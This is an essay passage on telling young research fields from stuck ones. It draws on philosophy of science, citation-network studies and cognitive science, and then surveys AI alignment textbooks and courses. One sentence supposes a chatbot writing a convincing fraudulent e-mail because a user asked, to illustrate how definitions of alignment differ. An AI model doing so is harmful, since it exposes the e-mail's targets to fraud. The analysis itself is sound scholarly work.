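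Suppose the better method works 50.1 percent of the time and the other 50 percent. A scientist with α = β = 1 tries the better method 1,000 times and gets only 480 successes. A result this low or lower happens about one time in ten. Her estimate is now 481/1,002, or 48 percent. If all her colleagues see the same result and nothing else about this method, they will probably switch to the other one. The other method goes on working about half the time, so they have no reason to switch back. Because they have stopped testing the better method, they won't discover that the 480 was bad luck. They all agree on the worse method, even though each of them has reasoned correctly from the evidence available.

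Zollman compared different patterns of contact between scientists. When every scientist saw everyone's results, the group agreed quickly but was more often wrong. When each saw only the results of two neighbours, one unlucky batch of results didn't lead everyone to abandon the better method, and the results of those who kept using it gradually spread. Making the scientists stubborn about their starting opinions had a similar benefit. But when they were both stubborn and poorly connected, they could disagree indefinitely, so Zollman concluded that diversity of opinion helps only if it eventually ends.

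*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor 2017) tested how far the benefit of limited contact between scientists depends on the model's parameters. It varied the success rate of the better method from 50.1 to 70 percent, the number of trials in each round from 1 to 6,000 and the number of scientists from 4 to 100. Limited contact helped only when there were few scientists, few trials in each round and very little difference between the methods, and in easier conditions it only slowed the scientists down.

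The smaller the gap between the methods, the more trials a researcher needs to detect it. For an 80 percent chance of telling 50.1 percent from 50 percent at the usual significance level, she needs about four million trials of each method. To tell 60 percent from 50 percent, she needs about 400 of each. With a gap that large, a single batch of 1,000 will rarely mislead anyone.

The ulcer case probably falls outside the range where the effect occurs, because the difference between the treatments was large. Antibiotics can cure most ulcers, whereas symptoms usually returned when patients stopped taking acid-reducing drugs. Palmer's mistake also came from a faulty method rather than an unlucky sample, and 10,000 more biopsies with the same stain would have made doctors more confident in it. His influence is uncertain too, because most researchers may have dropped the bacterial explanation before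 1954.

Rosenstock and colleagues think that models like Zollman's are best used to identify things that might happen in real communities and should be investigated, and they seem to be right. Zollman's more general conclusion, that a group does better if it keeps several options open for a while, holds up across a wider range of models than his claim about limited contact. For an outsider, the simpler warning is that a survey of ulcer specialists in 1965 would have found a strong consensus but would not have shown that hardly anyone was still testing the alternative.

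### When agreement is evidence of knowledge

The philosopher Boaz Miller argues in *When is consensus knowledge based?* that we should take researchers' consensus as a sign of knowledge only when knowledge explains it better than the alternatives do. Researchers may also agree because they share a bias, because they have a common enemy or for many other reasons. Miller gives three conditions under which knowledge is likely to be the best explanation.

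The first, which he calls social calibration, is that the researchers must share standards of evidence and basic concepts. Otherwise they may be using the same words for different beliefs. The second is that the evidence appears to come from several kinds of research that point to the same conclusion. The third is social diversity, which means people with different backgrounds, interests and political views accept the claim.

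The second condition matters because people who rely on the same evidence can all be wrong together. Suppose 101 researchers each have a 60 percent chance of judging a question correctly. If they judge independently, the majority will be right about 98 percent of the time. If they all defer to one study that has a 60 percent chance of being right, they will all agree but be right only 60 percent of the time.

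The ulcer consensus met this condition poorly. Researchers had several kinds of evidence that acid was involved, but the belief that bacteria couldn't live in the stomach relied heavily on one study and one technique.

Agreement on how to calculate in quantum mechanics meets all three conditions very well. The evidence comes from experiments on light, atoms, solids and much else. The quarrel over interpretation makes the agreement more convincing, since supporters of Bohr and Bohm, who would be glad to prove each other wrong, accept the same predictions. The Copenhagen interpretation's 36 percent support is less impressive, even as a minority view, because the people who chose it may not hold the same view. Among its supporters in *Nature*'s survey, 29 percent thought that the wavefunction represents something real, while 63 percent thought it was just information about probabilities.

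A diverse group with several kinds of evidence can meet Miller's conditions and still be wrong, and an outsider may find it hard to tell whether two kinds of evidence share a flaw. It is unclear which differences between people matter. Including both conservatives and liberals is a good check on research about taxation, but it probably does little for research about bacteria, where including people trained in different laboratory techniques would help more.

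Miriam Solomon goes further and denies that science should aim at consensus. In *Social Empiricism* (2001) she argues that scientists should divide their effort among competing theories as long as each has some empirical success that the others lack, and should all adopt one theory only when it has all the successes. By her standard, ulcer researchers agreed on the acid theory too early, because recoveries on antibiotics supported the bacterial theory and the acid theory didn't explain them well. Her rule gives less guidance about quantum mechanics, since most interpretations share the same successes.

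Helen Longino has a different reason for valuing dissent. She points out that data support a hypothesis only together with background assumptions, and an assumption that everyone in a field shares is one that nobody is likely to question. Palmer's readers, for example, had to assume that his stain would have shown any bacteria that were there. In *The Fate of Knowledge* (2002) she sets out four requirements for a scientific community:

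- It has public places for criticism, such as journals and conferences.
- Its members change their views in response to criticism.
- They share some standards, so that critics can appeal to something.
- They judge an argument on its merits, whatever the power of the person who makes it.

Popper's complaint about how normal scientists learn was in a way a complaint that their training weakens the second of these.

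Dissent can also be worthless or dishonest. For decades, tobacco companies paid for research that helped prolong the dispute over smoking and cancer. Longino's second requirement partly addresses this problem, because it also applies to dissenters. Someone who repeats an objection after others have answered it is no longer contributing to the kind of discussion she has in mind. But a field still has to decide when an objection has been answered, and the people who decide usually hold the majority view. Lykoudis's critics, for example, presumably thought that Palmer had answered him.

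Solomon's and Longino's work weakens the case for treating disagreement as a sign of immaturity. A field with two theories, each of which explains something the other can't, may be in better condition than a field that has settled on one of them. To judge whether it is, an observer would have to look at what each side has explained and whether the two sides respond to each other, and a survey's agreement rate doesn't show either.

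### Philosophy's missing convergence

Philosophers have disagreed about some of their questions for over two thousand years, and many of them see this as a failure. Chalmers, in *Why Isn’t There More Progress in Philosophy?*, takes it for granted that there has been some progress, and asks why there hasn't been more. His main claim, as The Philosophers' Magazine's *David Chalmers Argument Junkie* quotes it, is that philosophers have not achieved "large collective convergence to the truth" on the big questions. These include how the mind relates to the body, and whether we have free will. The argument for the claim is short:

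1. Philosophers have not come to agree, to any large extent, on the big questions.
2. If they had largely converged on the truth about these questions, they would have come to agree.
3. So they have not largely converged on the truth.

In this argument, agreement is necessary but not sufficient for collective progress, so cases like ulcers don't count against it. The argument is also compatible with some philosophers knowing the answers. If Aristotle was right about free will and most of his successors were wrong, he had the answer but the field didn't converge on it.

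The first premise relies on surveys. In 2009 David Bourget and David Chalmers put 30 questions to about 1,000 professional philosophers. Among those who took a side, the answers to major questions typically split 50–50, 60–40 or 70–30. *Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers 2023) reports on a larger survey from 2020, which had around 2,000 respondents and 100 questions. About 59 percent accepted or leaned towards the view that free will is compatible with determinism. On the mind, 52 percent favoured physicalism, the view that everything mental is physical, and 32 percent rejected it. About a third supported each of the three main theories in ethics.

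Philosophers agreed much more on a few questions. About 80 percent thought there is an external world and we can know about it, more than twice the share of physicists in *Nature*'s survey who favoured Copenhagen. Comparing only the most popular answers to these two questions would make philosophy look more settled than physics.

Chalmers takes the big questions from a field's past debates and asks how many have since been settled. This answers the objection that the big questions of any field are the ones its members haven't answered yet, as with string theory in physics. In 1900 some eminent physicists and chemists still doubted that atoms exist, and within about ten years almost none did. Philosophers still disagree about free will, as they did in 1900.

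Daniel Stoljar replied in *Philosophical Progress* (2017) that philosophers have solved many of their old problems, and that we overlook this because new problems go by the same names. A philosopher who works on "the mind–body problem" today is not usually asking how an immaterial soul moves the body through a gland in the brain, as Descartes did. This is a reasonable point, but it could make progress too easy to claim, because philosophers may have answered Descartes's question or just lost interest in it. One would have to go through the history of each problem to find out which.

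Another reply is that the successful parts of philosophy become separate fields. Physics and psychology both began as parts of philosophy and separated once people had reliable ways to study them. Nobody has found such a method for the questions that remain, so philosophers will always disagree about them in surveys. This explains much of the disagreement and makes it less embarrassing, but it doesn't make philosophy as it is now any more mature.

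*Are Philosophers Absurd?* (2026) identifies a problem that may be more serious than the survey results. It describes how philosophers have divided their big questions into small ones, as scientists do, but can't easily combine the answers because they are very suspicious of taking each other's answers for granted. A physicist who rejects the many-worlds interpretation will still use measurements made by someone who accepts it, while a philosopher who needs a colleague's conclusion will usually want to go through the argument again. Philosophers may be right to be suspicious, since a bad argument can convince everyone who shares its assumptions, and usually no experiment would expose it. But a field whose members have to recheck each other's arguments has little settled knowledge to build on, even where most of them would give the same answer in a survey.

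## How to tell a young field from a stuck one

A young field and a stuck one both lack textbooks and agreement, so an observer who looks only once will have trouble telling them apart. Researchers in a ten-year-old field may well be right to blame their disagreement on a lack of time, but that can't explain why philosophers still disagree about free will. It helps to list the possible reasons why a field lacks textbooks and agreement, because reasons that fit the present equally well lead to different predictions about the next ten years.

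### Six explanations and what they predict

A field without a textbook may just be young. Its researchers may be settling questions, but each one takes several years, and nobody can write a useful chapter on a question until it is answered.

The subject may also be complex, in which case researchers will settle narrow questions long before broad ones. For example, ecologists can agree on what killed the fish in one lake without having a general theory of how lake ecosystems work.

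Some fields study something that changes faster than people can write textbooks about it. Computer security is partly such a field. A cryptography textbook from 1995 is still mostly sound because the mathematics hasn't changed, but a guide to breaking into the operating systems of 1995 now has only historical interest. Researchers in such a field may know a great deal at any given time and still have little worth putting in a textbook.

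Incentives can also leave a field without a textbook. Writing one takes years, and a researcher who spends those years on papers will usually have a better career. If everyone in the field also reads preprints and shares code, few people will miss having a textbook.

A new field may also rely on an older one's textbooks. Students of bioinformatics, who use computers to analyse genetic data, can learn most of what they need from books on biology and statistics. Textbook authors in the older field may add the new field's results to later editions, so the new field never needs its own textbook.

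The last possibility is that researchers have really failed to settle anything. They hold the positions their teachers held, and newcomers pick a side.

| Explanation | What to expect over ten years | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The field is young | Disputes close one after another, and rival textbooks start to overlap | The same people have the same disputes |
| The subject is complex | Researchers settle narrow questions slowly and leave broad ones open | Even narrow questions stay open |
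| The object keeps changing | Methods last while particular findings expire | Old findings still hold for new cases, but nobody has collected them |
| Books bring little reward | Courses, review articles and shared code do a textbook's job, and a book appears if someone pays for it | A paid team of authors can't agree on the contents |
| An older field's books cover the basics | Newcomers from that field start useful work quickly, and its textbooks gain a chapter | Well-trained newcomers can't judge which of the new work is good |
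| The field has settled nothing | Old positions return under new names | People build on a result without arguing for it again |

Several of these can be true together, and the first five are convenient excuses for a field in the sixth position. Its members can always say that they need more time or that the subject is hard. Such an excuse should be taken seriously only if the person offering it will say what would show it to be wrong, which is what the right-hand column is for.

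### Why age changes the evidence

Age matters because a missing textbook is normal in a new field and odd in an old one. Bayes's rule gives the probability that a field is stuck, given that it lacks an agreed textbook:

P(stuck | no textbook) = P(no textbook | stuck) P(stuck) / [P(no textbook | stuck) P(stuck) + P(no textbook | healthy) P(healthy)].

The following numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured them. Suppose that 90 percent of healthy fields and 95 percent of stuck ones lack an agreed textbook ten years after they begin. If an observer starts with even odds, finding no textbook raises the probability that the field is stuck to

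0.95 × 0.5 / (0.95 × 0.5 + 0.90 × 0.5) ≈ 0.51.

She has learned almost nothing. Now suppose that after forty years 20 percent of healthy fields and 90 percent of stuck ones still lack a textbook. By the same calculation, the probability that a field without a textbook is stuck is 0.90 / (0.90 + 0.20), or about 82 percent.

Finding a textbook at ten years lowers the probability that the field is stuck from 50 to 33 percent, and finding one at forty years lowers it from 50 to 11 percent. On these numbers, an early textbook is stronger evidence that a field is healthy than the early lack of one is that the field is stuck.

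An observer who doesn't start from even odds will reach a different estimate. If she thinks that four in five new fields get stuck, the lack of a textbook after ten years raises her estimate that a field is stuck from 80 to only 81 percent. She may be right to be so pessimistic, but almost all of her pessimism comes from what she believes about new fields in general.

It would be useful to know how long healthy fields take to get a textbook, because the most important figure here is the share that still have none at each age.

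### Three fields that got their textbooks

Molecular biology, plate tectonics and reinforcement learning (the study of how machines can learn from rewards) all have well-known early textbooks. How long each textbook took to appear depends heavily on the date chosen as the field's start.

| Field | Earlier starting point | Later starting point | Textbook | Years from each start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
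| Molecular biology | 1944: Oswald Avery and colleagues report that DNA carries hereditary traits | 1953: the double helix | 1965: James Watson, *Molecular Biology of the Gene* | 21 or 12 |
| Plate tectonics | 1912: Alfred Wegener proposes that continents drift | 1967: the first papers on rigid moving plates | 1973: Xavier Le Pichon and two colleagues, *Plate Tectonics* | 61 or 6 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1959: Arthur Samuel describes a program that learns to play checkers | 1983: Andrew Barto, Richard Sutton and Charles Anderson publish a program that learns to balance a pole | 1998: Sutton and Barto, *Reinforcement Learning* | 39 or 15 |

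The textbooks took 6 to 15 years counting from the later dates, or 21 to 61 counting from the earlier ones. The later dates look natural now because everyone knows which work turned out to matter. Someone in 1960 could not have known that plate tectonics would be dated from 1967.

In each case, at least one author of the textbook had done some of the founding work. Watson's book came out a year before biologists finished working out the genetic code, the field's most famous problem. But a founder's textbook, like Mendeleev's in 1871, is at first only its authors' view of the field.

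Plate tectonics also got its textbook quickly because geology already had textbooks, departments and many trained people, so geologists only had to replace a theory.

The earlier history of the same field shows the risk of judging by age alone. In 1952, forty years after Wegener's proposal, most geologists rejected continental drift, and many who took it seriously still argued from matching coastlines and fossils. An observer using the illustrative figures above would have estimated an 82 percent chance that this line of research was stuck. It was stuck, in a sense, but the evidence that ended the dispute came largely from sea-floor surveys, most of which ships made after the Second World War. So when judging an old dispute, it helps to ask whether anyone is about to observe something new that bears on it.

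These three cases can't supply the percentages for Bayes's rule, because all of them are successes that people remember partly for their textbooks. If 100 fields begin in the same year, 30 get a standard textbook after an average of 15 years, and 70 never get one, a historian who collects dates from famous textbooks will find an average wait of 15 years and no failures. To estimate the percentages, someone would have to list the new fields of a decade such as the 1960s, including the forgotten ones, and check each at ten, twenty and forty years.

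An early textbook doesn't guarantee that a field will last, either. Norbert Wiener launched cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, with a book in 1948, and Ross Ashby published *An Introduction to Cybernetics* in 1956. Most of the field's ideas later passed into control engineering, computer science and other subjects, and few universities now have a department of cybernetics.

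Chavalarias and Cointet (2013), in *Phylomemetic Patterns in Science Evolution*, used an automated method to reconstruct scientific fields from digital libraries and trace how one field descends from another. They describe a typical life cycle in which a field becomes more cohesive after it emerges and later renews its concepts by branching or merging with other fields. They also found that a field's density, a measure of how tightly it holds together, correlates with its age and with whether it survives in the short term. A new field that isn't becoming more cohesive would therefore be unusual, though a field can be cohesive because its researchers share a topic, even if they disagree about it.

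### Cognitive science after forty years

Cognitive science, which grew out of the idea that thinking is a kind of computation, is the best-studied field that did not unify. A 1978 report for the Sloan Foundation, which was funding the field, described six contributing disciplines: psychology, artificial intelligence, linguistics, philosophy, neuroscience and anthropology. The journal *Cognitive Science* started in 1977, and the Cognitive Science Society followed in 1979.

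Forty years later, Núñez, Allen and colleagues (2019), in *What happened to cognitive science?*, asked whether the six had become one field. They used four indicators:

- the departments of the authors who publish in *Cognitive Science*
- the journals that it cites and that cite it, in 2000, 2007 and 2014
- the subjects in which cognitive science faculty took their doctorates
- the courses that North American universities require for an undergraduate degree in the subject

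The two bibliometric indicators showed that psychology had largely absorbed cognitive science. Anthropology was almost absent from the 1,020 articles published since 2000. The two institutional indicators showed that universities disagree about what a cognitive scientist should know, and that none required a course in anthropology. The field has textbooks, including Paul Thagard's *Mind*, but departments have not agreed on what to teach from them.

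Núñez and colleagues interpret the result using the ideas of the philosopher Imre Lakatos. Lakatos thought that scientists work in research programmes, each with a "hard core" of assumptions that its members refuse to give up. When a prediction fails, they adjust a "protective belt" of secondary hypotheses around the hard core. The programme is progressive if these adjustments lead to new discoveries and degenerating if they only explain away failures. Núñez and colleagues argue that cognitive scientists never built a protective belt, because schools within the field attacked the hard core itself, the idea that thinking is computation. They conclude that cognitive science was an unsuccessful research programme.

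The society's other journal, *Topics in Cognitive Science*, published eleven commentaries on the article. In *Response to Núñez et al.’s (2019) ‘What happened to cognitive science?’*, McShane, Bringsjord and colleagues (2019) claimed that the criteria misrepresented a thriving field. In *What Should Cognitive Science Look Like?*, Schunn (2019) thought it was too early to announce the field's end.

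The most direct objection is that nobody promised a unified theory. Gentner (2019), in *Cognitive Science Is and Should Be Pluralistic*, asked two of the society's founders whether they had expected one. Donald Norman said he had "most definitely" not expected a single coherent view of cognition, and that no discipline has one. Allan Collins said he hadn't thought about it, and that the founders had just wanted a journal for related work in artificial intelligence, psychology and computational linguistics. Gentner adds that this openness helped the field. In the 1980s, many cognitive scientists who thought of the mind as manipulating symbols fought bitterly with supporters of neural networks, but the journal published both sides. If the founders had settled on one theory in 1978, the field might have missed neural networks.

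Two founders' memories after forty years are fairly weak evidence of what everyone intended, especially as both had just read an article calling their field a failure. Norman's point about other disciplines is better. Physicists have no single theory that covers everything they study, either. But they agree on what a physics student must learn, and Norman's point doesn't explain why cognitive scientists have no such agreement.

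Gentner accepts the finding about psychology. She had counted authors in the journal's first two issues of 1978 and of every tenth year after that, and found that the share of psychologists rose from about a quarter to more than half by 2008. She had predicted, presumably with some irony, that they would be the only ones left by 2038. Later figures that she cites show psychology's share of submissions falling from 78 percent in 2002–2006 to 71 percent in 2015–2019, so the takeover may have stopped. Submissions from artificial intelligence and computer science fell from 25 to 12 percent. (The shares can add up to more than 100 because an author may list several fields.)

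Bender (2019), in *The Value of Diversity in Cognitive Science*, found more variety in *Topics in Cognitive Science*. About 12 percent of the articles in its themed collections dealt with anthropology or culture or used anthropological methods, and 13 of its 42 themes included anthropological work. The journal's editors look for neglected subjects, so her count reflects their preferences more than what cognitive scientists normally do. Her criticism of the citation data is stronger. She describes an interdisciplinary paper in which over half of the 51 references were anthropological but only two were to anthropology journals, because anthropologists often publish in books. A count of journal citations would have missed nearly all the anthropological references. She doesn't think these problems change the overall picture, and she agrees that the evidence on training is discouraging.

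Núñez and colleagues later answered the commentaries by stressing the difference between a multidisciplinary field, where people from several disciplines work side by side, and an interdisciplinary one, where they form something new. In their view, cognitive science started as a multidisciplinary field and never became interdisciplinary.

That seems right as a description of the institutions, and after forty years, youth is a poor excuse. But it doesn't follow that research on the mind got stuck. Núñez and colleagues themselves call the current study of the mind exciting and say it has left the cognitive revolution behind. Much of what cognitive scientists learned about memory, attention and language is now in psychology textbooks, as we would expect if an older field had absorbed the results. A field can therefore fail as a discipline while research on its subject makes good progress, and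 anyone who calls a field stuck should say whether they mean the discipline or the research.

### Following a dispute until it closes

The explanations in the table differ mainly in what happens to disputes over time, so it would help to follow individual disputes. Disagreement rates for whole disciplines are too coarse for this. Lamers and colleagues found that the overall share of citing sentences that express disagreement changed little between 2000 and 2015, though it did change in some fields. A steady rate could mean that researchers never settle anything, or that they settle one question and start arguing about the next.

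Shwed and Bearman (2010), in *The temporal structure of scientific consensus formation*, followed single questions instead. They wanted a method that doesn't depend on experts, who may be parties to the dispute. It works roughly like this:

1. Search a database for every paper on a question, such as whether sunlight causes cancer.
2. Divide the papers into overlapping periods, and record which papers cite which within each period.
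3. Let an algorithm sort the papers into groups that mostly cite their own members.
4. Measure how strongly the network divides into these groups, and see how this changes from period to period.

The measure in the last step is modularity. It compares the citations inside groups with the number we would expect if papers cited each other at random:

Q = Σ [(share of all citations that fall inside the group) − (group's share of all citation ends)²],

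where the sum covers all the groups and each citation has two ends, one at the citing paper and one at the cited paper.

Suppose there are two groups, each with half the citation ends. If 45 percent of citations fall inside each group, the modularity, Q, is 2 × (0.45 − 0.25), or 0.40. If the groups cite each other more, so that only 30 percent of citations fall inside each, Q drops to 2 × (0.30 − 0.25), or 0.10. Modularity also depends on the size of the network, so Shwed and Bearman divide it by the logarithm of the number of papers.

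They applied the method to questions that scientists had settled, including whether cancer is caused by smoking, which does cause it, or by coffee, which does not. They then applied it to two questions that were publicly contested at the time, whether mobile phones cause cancer and whether vaccines cause autism.

In *Symmetry Is Beautiful*, Shwed and Bearman (2012) summarise the three patterns they found. Research on climate change followed a spiral, in which scientists quickly answered a question and used the answer to ask new ones. In a spiral, modularity falls and stays low because the new papers all link back to the same results. Smoking research in the 1950s was cyclical because scientists kept returning to the same question. Research on vaccines and autism was flat. Scientists weren't divided, but they kept responding to irrelevant criticism from outside.

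We would expect a healthy young field to produce the spiral and a stuck one to produce the cycle. But smoking research left the cycle, so a cycle can't show that a dispute will never end. The flat pattern shows that a loud public argument may be a poor guide to how much researchers disagree.

adams and Light (2015), in *Scientific consensus, the law, and same sex parenting outcomes*, tried the method on a question before the US Supreme Court, which was whether children of same-sex couples fare differently from other children. Modularity was high until the mid-1980s, fell sharply until the mid-1990s and then stayed low, which is a spiral. Modularity can't show what researchers have agreed on, so adams and Light also read the most-cited papers from several periods. Early ones had mixed results, while later ones mostly found no difference.

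Their results also depended on which papers they included. The search returned 19,430 usable publications, many of them irrelevant, such as studies of same-sex twins. When adams and Light kept only papers close to those cited in the court documents, the pattern was the same but agreement seemed to arrive later. They also left out the earliest years, which had too few papers to give stable scores. A small new field, the kind people most want to assess, would have this problem throughout.

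Bruggeman, Traag and Uitermark (2012), in *Detecting Communities through Network Data*, objected that Shwed and Bearman's method treats a missing citation as disagreement, although some citations are hostile. Two camps that cite each other only to criticize would look united. Shwed and Bearman replied that separating friendly from hostile citations requires expert judgement, which they had set out to avoid. This explains their choice but doesn't remove the error. For a small literature, the sensible compromise is probably to use the network to find the groups and then read some of the papers, as adams and Light did.

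According to Evans and colleagues, Shwed and Bearman also warn against using the method on whole disciplines, where "benign contestation" is normal. A map of all biology would show deep divisions because botanists rarely cite people who study nerve cells, even though the two groups aren't in dispute. To compare a young field with a stuck one, we would have to pick particular questions in each in advance and follow them for a decade or so. Anyone who picks the questions afterwards can find a dispute that closed or one that didn't.

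### When a stable canon is a bad sign

*Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* (Chu and Evans, 2021) examined 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects, and found that the most-cited papers (the "canon") change less as a field publishes more papers per year. This is a reason to doubt that a stable body of accepted work should count in a field's favour, as it has so far.

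"Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science" compared each year's ranking of a field's 50 most-cited papers with the next year's. The predicted correlation was 0.25 for a field that publishes 1,000 papers a year and 0.74 for one that publishes 100,000. In electrical engineering, the top 1 percent of papers received 8.6 percent of citations when the field published about 10,000 papers a year and 16.7 percent when it published 100,000. In the largest fields, the top papers lost no citations on average from one year to the next, while papers just outside the top 1 percent lost about 17 percent.

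Chu and Evans suggest two reasons why a field that publishes many papers can get stuck. Readers who can't keep up start judging a new paper by how it relates to famous ones, so authors present their work as a small extension of something everyone knows. New ideas also compete with each other, and when many arrive at once, they can stop any one of them from spreading through the field, much as sand dropped quickly on a pile causes many small slides that interfere with each other instead of one large avalanche. The data on how papers become famous fit this idea. In a field with 1,000 papers a year, a paper that eventually reached the top 0.1 percent typically took about nine years to get there. In a field with 100,000, it took less than a year, so it can't have become famous by slowly winning over readers.

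A less worrying explanation is that large fields are often old, and old fields have found good results to build on. Chu and Evans admit in the paper's *Supplementary Information* that they can't rule this out. They estimate that, within a field, a tenfold increase in papers per year raises the correlation between rankings by 0.09, about as much as 15 years of ageing. By that estimate, going from 1,000 to 100,000 papers a year would raise it by about 0.18, a little over a third of the gap between 0.25 and 0.74. Size seems to matter, but much of the raw difference must come from age or other differences between fields.

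A field's most-cited papers also don't quite match its core knowledge. Physicists rarely cite Newton or Maxwell, because the most settled knowledge is in textbooks and needs no reference. Papers that remain among the most cited for decades often describe tools. One of the most-cited papers ever published, by Oliver Lowry and colleagues in 1951, explains how to measure the amount of protein in a sample. Biochemists cited it year after year because they needed to measure protein, not because their field was stuck.

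Still, the study gives reason to ask what keeps a field's canon in place before taking its stability as a sign of health. A result's survival is good evidence if researchers have tried to replace it and failed, but much weaker evidence if they are too busy to read anything that might replace it.

It is somewhat easier to tell a young field from a stuck one when the field is small. By Chu and Evans's figures, the most-cited papers should change often in a field that publishes a few hundred papers a year, because its members can still read most new work. If the same ten papers have stayed at the top for a decade anyway, the number of papers can't be the reason. Either those ten are very good or useful, or researchers have stopped looking for better ones.

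## Textbooks, courses and shared methods in AI alignment

By October 2026, AI alignment had two free textbooks, a long survey article and a number of courses. Arguments that the field is immature usually include the claim that it has no textbooks, which is literally false. It is harder to say whether the textbooks, survey and courses together give an account of the field that most of its researchers would accept.

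### Two textbooks and a survey

The computer scientist Dan Hendrycks (2025) wrote one of the textbooks, *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*, for advanced undergraduates and graduate students. He wanted to bring together scattered knowledge about AI risk and make the main ideas more precise.

The book covers AI safety broadly, and alignment is a fairly small part of it. Of roughly 490 pages, 61 are about the safety of individual AI systems, and alignment is one of five topics in that chapter. Collective action problems, such as companies cutting corners on safety because they fear losing to a competitor, get 84 pages. The book also reflects its author's view of the field. Four of the chapter's five topics (monitoring, robustness, alignment and systemic safety) are the four that Hendrycks and three colleagues proposed in a 2021 paper, *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*.

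The other textbook is the *AI Safety Atlas* (Grey, Segerie and colleagues, 2024), an online book from the French Center for AI Safety. It has nine chapters and, by its authors' count, more than 600 pages. It covers alignment in more depth, with separate chapters on specifying what an AI system should do, whether the goals it learns carry over to new situations, supervising systems more capable than people, and interpretability.

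In two applications to Manifund, a website where people raise money for projects, Grey and Segerie gave their reasons for writing the textbook. They complained that existing courses were mostly lists of links to papers and blog posts. Each reading assumed background that newcomers didn't have, so students followed its links to further posts and got lost. Researchers also had several names for closely related ideas, such as "reward hacking", "specification gaming" and "proxy gaming". In the later application, they called the result research debt, the extra effort that every newcomer has to make because nobody has explained earlier work well.

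People writing an alignment textbook thought few researchers write explanations because new results earn more citations and prestige. Their own project gives some evidence for this, though blaming incentives is also a convenient excuse for a field without a textbook. The book was about half finished when they asked for money. Donors then paid for six months of work, after which it had nine chapters. However, they had already worked on it for seven or eight months without funding.

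*AI Alignment: A Comprehensive Survey*, which Jiaming Ji of Peking University and many colleagues first posted in 2023, divides the field into "forward alignment", which means training systems to behave well, and "backward alignment", which means checking trained systems and governing their use. It organizes the literature for researchers and doesn't teach the subject step by step.

### Courses and their reading lists

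Grey and Segerie also looked at AI safety courses around the world and reported that most used the syllabus of AI Safety Fundamentals, an online course from the non-profit BlueDot, or a slight variation on it. Their check was informal and they had a book to promote, but if they are right, students in many countries were reading much the same papers. That looks like a shared core, but most courses were copying one organisation's list, so the similarity is weak evidence of what independent teachers would have chosen.

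Segerie taught an accredited course, the Turing Seminar, at two French universities. In his CV, he describes it as the first EU university-accredited course on the safety of general-purpose AI (Segerie, 2026). He based it loosely on the BlueDot syllabus and later turned it into the Atlas.

About three-quarters of the students reported as using the Atlas met it in courses started by Segerie, one of its authors, which makes the figures less impressive. The second application lists about 250 students a year at ML4Good boot camps, which Segerie founded, and 100 at the French universities, in a course Segerie created. It also lists 80 a year in a programme called AI Safety Collab and 30 to 50 at the University of British Columbia. These last two groups are better evidence, because their organisers chose the Atlas and then decided to use it again.

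### What the books have in common

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* is a useful comparison because it was not written for students. Its more than 100 contributors, from 13 countries, met in Singapore in May 2026 and in July published a list of the research they consider most important. They included people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba and Huawei, as well as universities and government institutes. The Consensus complements the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), which reviews the evidence on what AI systems can do and what risks they pose.

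The table compares the two textbooks with the Consensus. A work counts as covering a topic only if the topic has its own chapter or section, or is a main subject of a broader one.

| Topic | Hendrycks | Atlas | Singapore Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing what AI systems can do and tend to do | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Interpretability | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Systems that exploit a badly specified goal | Yes | Yes | Yes |
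| Deception and power-seeking | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Robustness to deliberate attacks | Yes | No | Yes |
| Safety engineering | Yes | No | Yes |
| Interaction between many AI systems | Yes | No | Yes |
| Supervising systems more capable than people | No | Yes | Yes |
| Governance and policy | Yes | Yes | No |
| Goals that carry over wrongly to new situations | No | Yes | No |
| Complex systems theory | Yes | No | No |
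| Safety of models that anyone can download | No | No | Yes |

All three works and the survey by Ji and colleagues cover the first four topics. Some of the gaps have simple explanations. The organisers of the Consensus excluded policy research, and Grey and Segerie say they left systems theory for a possible later chapter.

This comparison is rough because it relies on outlines and summaries, counts a few pages as much as a long chapter, and could produce a different number of matches if topics were split or merged. The three works also aren't independent, since Hendrycks contributed to the Consensus, which cites his book.

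More importantly, the shared topics are mostly problems, so they are weak evidence of agreement, like the shared chapter titles in psychology textbooks. The Consensus describes the evaluation of AI systems as an immature field and the practical value of mechanistic interpretability as unclear. It calls the science "comparatively mature" in one area, preventing AI-generated images of child abuse, where the main obstacle, in its contributors' view, is getting companies to adopt existing methods. Their agreement is also partly a product of the procedure. The organisers revised the text over several rounds to find points of broad agreement, so it probably leaves out or softens whatever the participants disputed.

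The works also define alignment somewhat differently. According to the Consensus, researchers use many definitions, "not all of which are compatible". A common one refers to an AI system's goals, values and behaviour. But scientists don't know whether today's systems have coherent goals or values, so in practice most researchers work on "ensuring that AI behaves as intended". Ji and colleagues want systems to act in line with human intentions and values. Hendrycks's section on alignment is about techniques to "control AI systems and make them less hazardous", as quoted in Clawdemy's *References* (notes for an online course).

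These differences can affect whether a particular system counts as aligned. Suppose a chatbot writes a convincing fraudulent e-mail because a user asked for one. It has done what the user intended, but it has gone against its developer's intentions and most people's values. A student who called the chatbot aligned could therefore be right according to one book and wrong according to another.

### Material that lasts, and exercises with answers

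Alignment has the first of the four properties that can make a field's textbooks informative, since textbooks exist. It partly has the second, because rival books cover some of the same material. Neither textbook is old enough for us to know whether its contents will last.

There is an early hint that agent foundations may not be part of the field's core. Agent foundations is the mathematical study of what it means for something to have goals and make decisions, and some of the first alignment researchers thought it essential. Grey and Segerie's first application planned ten chapters, and the nine in the Atlas by September 2025 match all of them except the one on agent foundations. Hendrycks's textbook has no chapter on the subject, and the Consensus has no section on it. Researchers may have decided that it isn't part of the core, or it may just be the hardest chapter to write.

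Exercises with agreed answers, the fourth property, exist mainly in the technical courses. Students on courses that use Hendrycks's book or the Atlas mostly meet to discuss questions such as which risks are most serious, and two good teachers could mark the same answer differently. Students of ARENA, which trains people to do technical alignment research, write code. In one exercise they look inside a small language model for "induction heads", components that help it continue a repeated pattern. If "Mrs Dursley" has appeared once in a text, an induction head makes the model more likely to predict "Dursley" after the next "Mrs".

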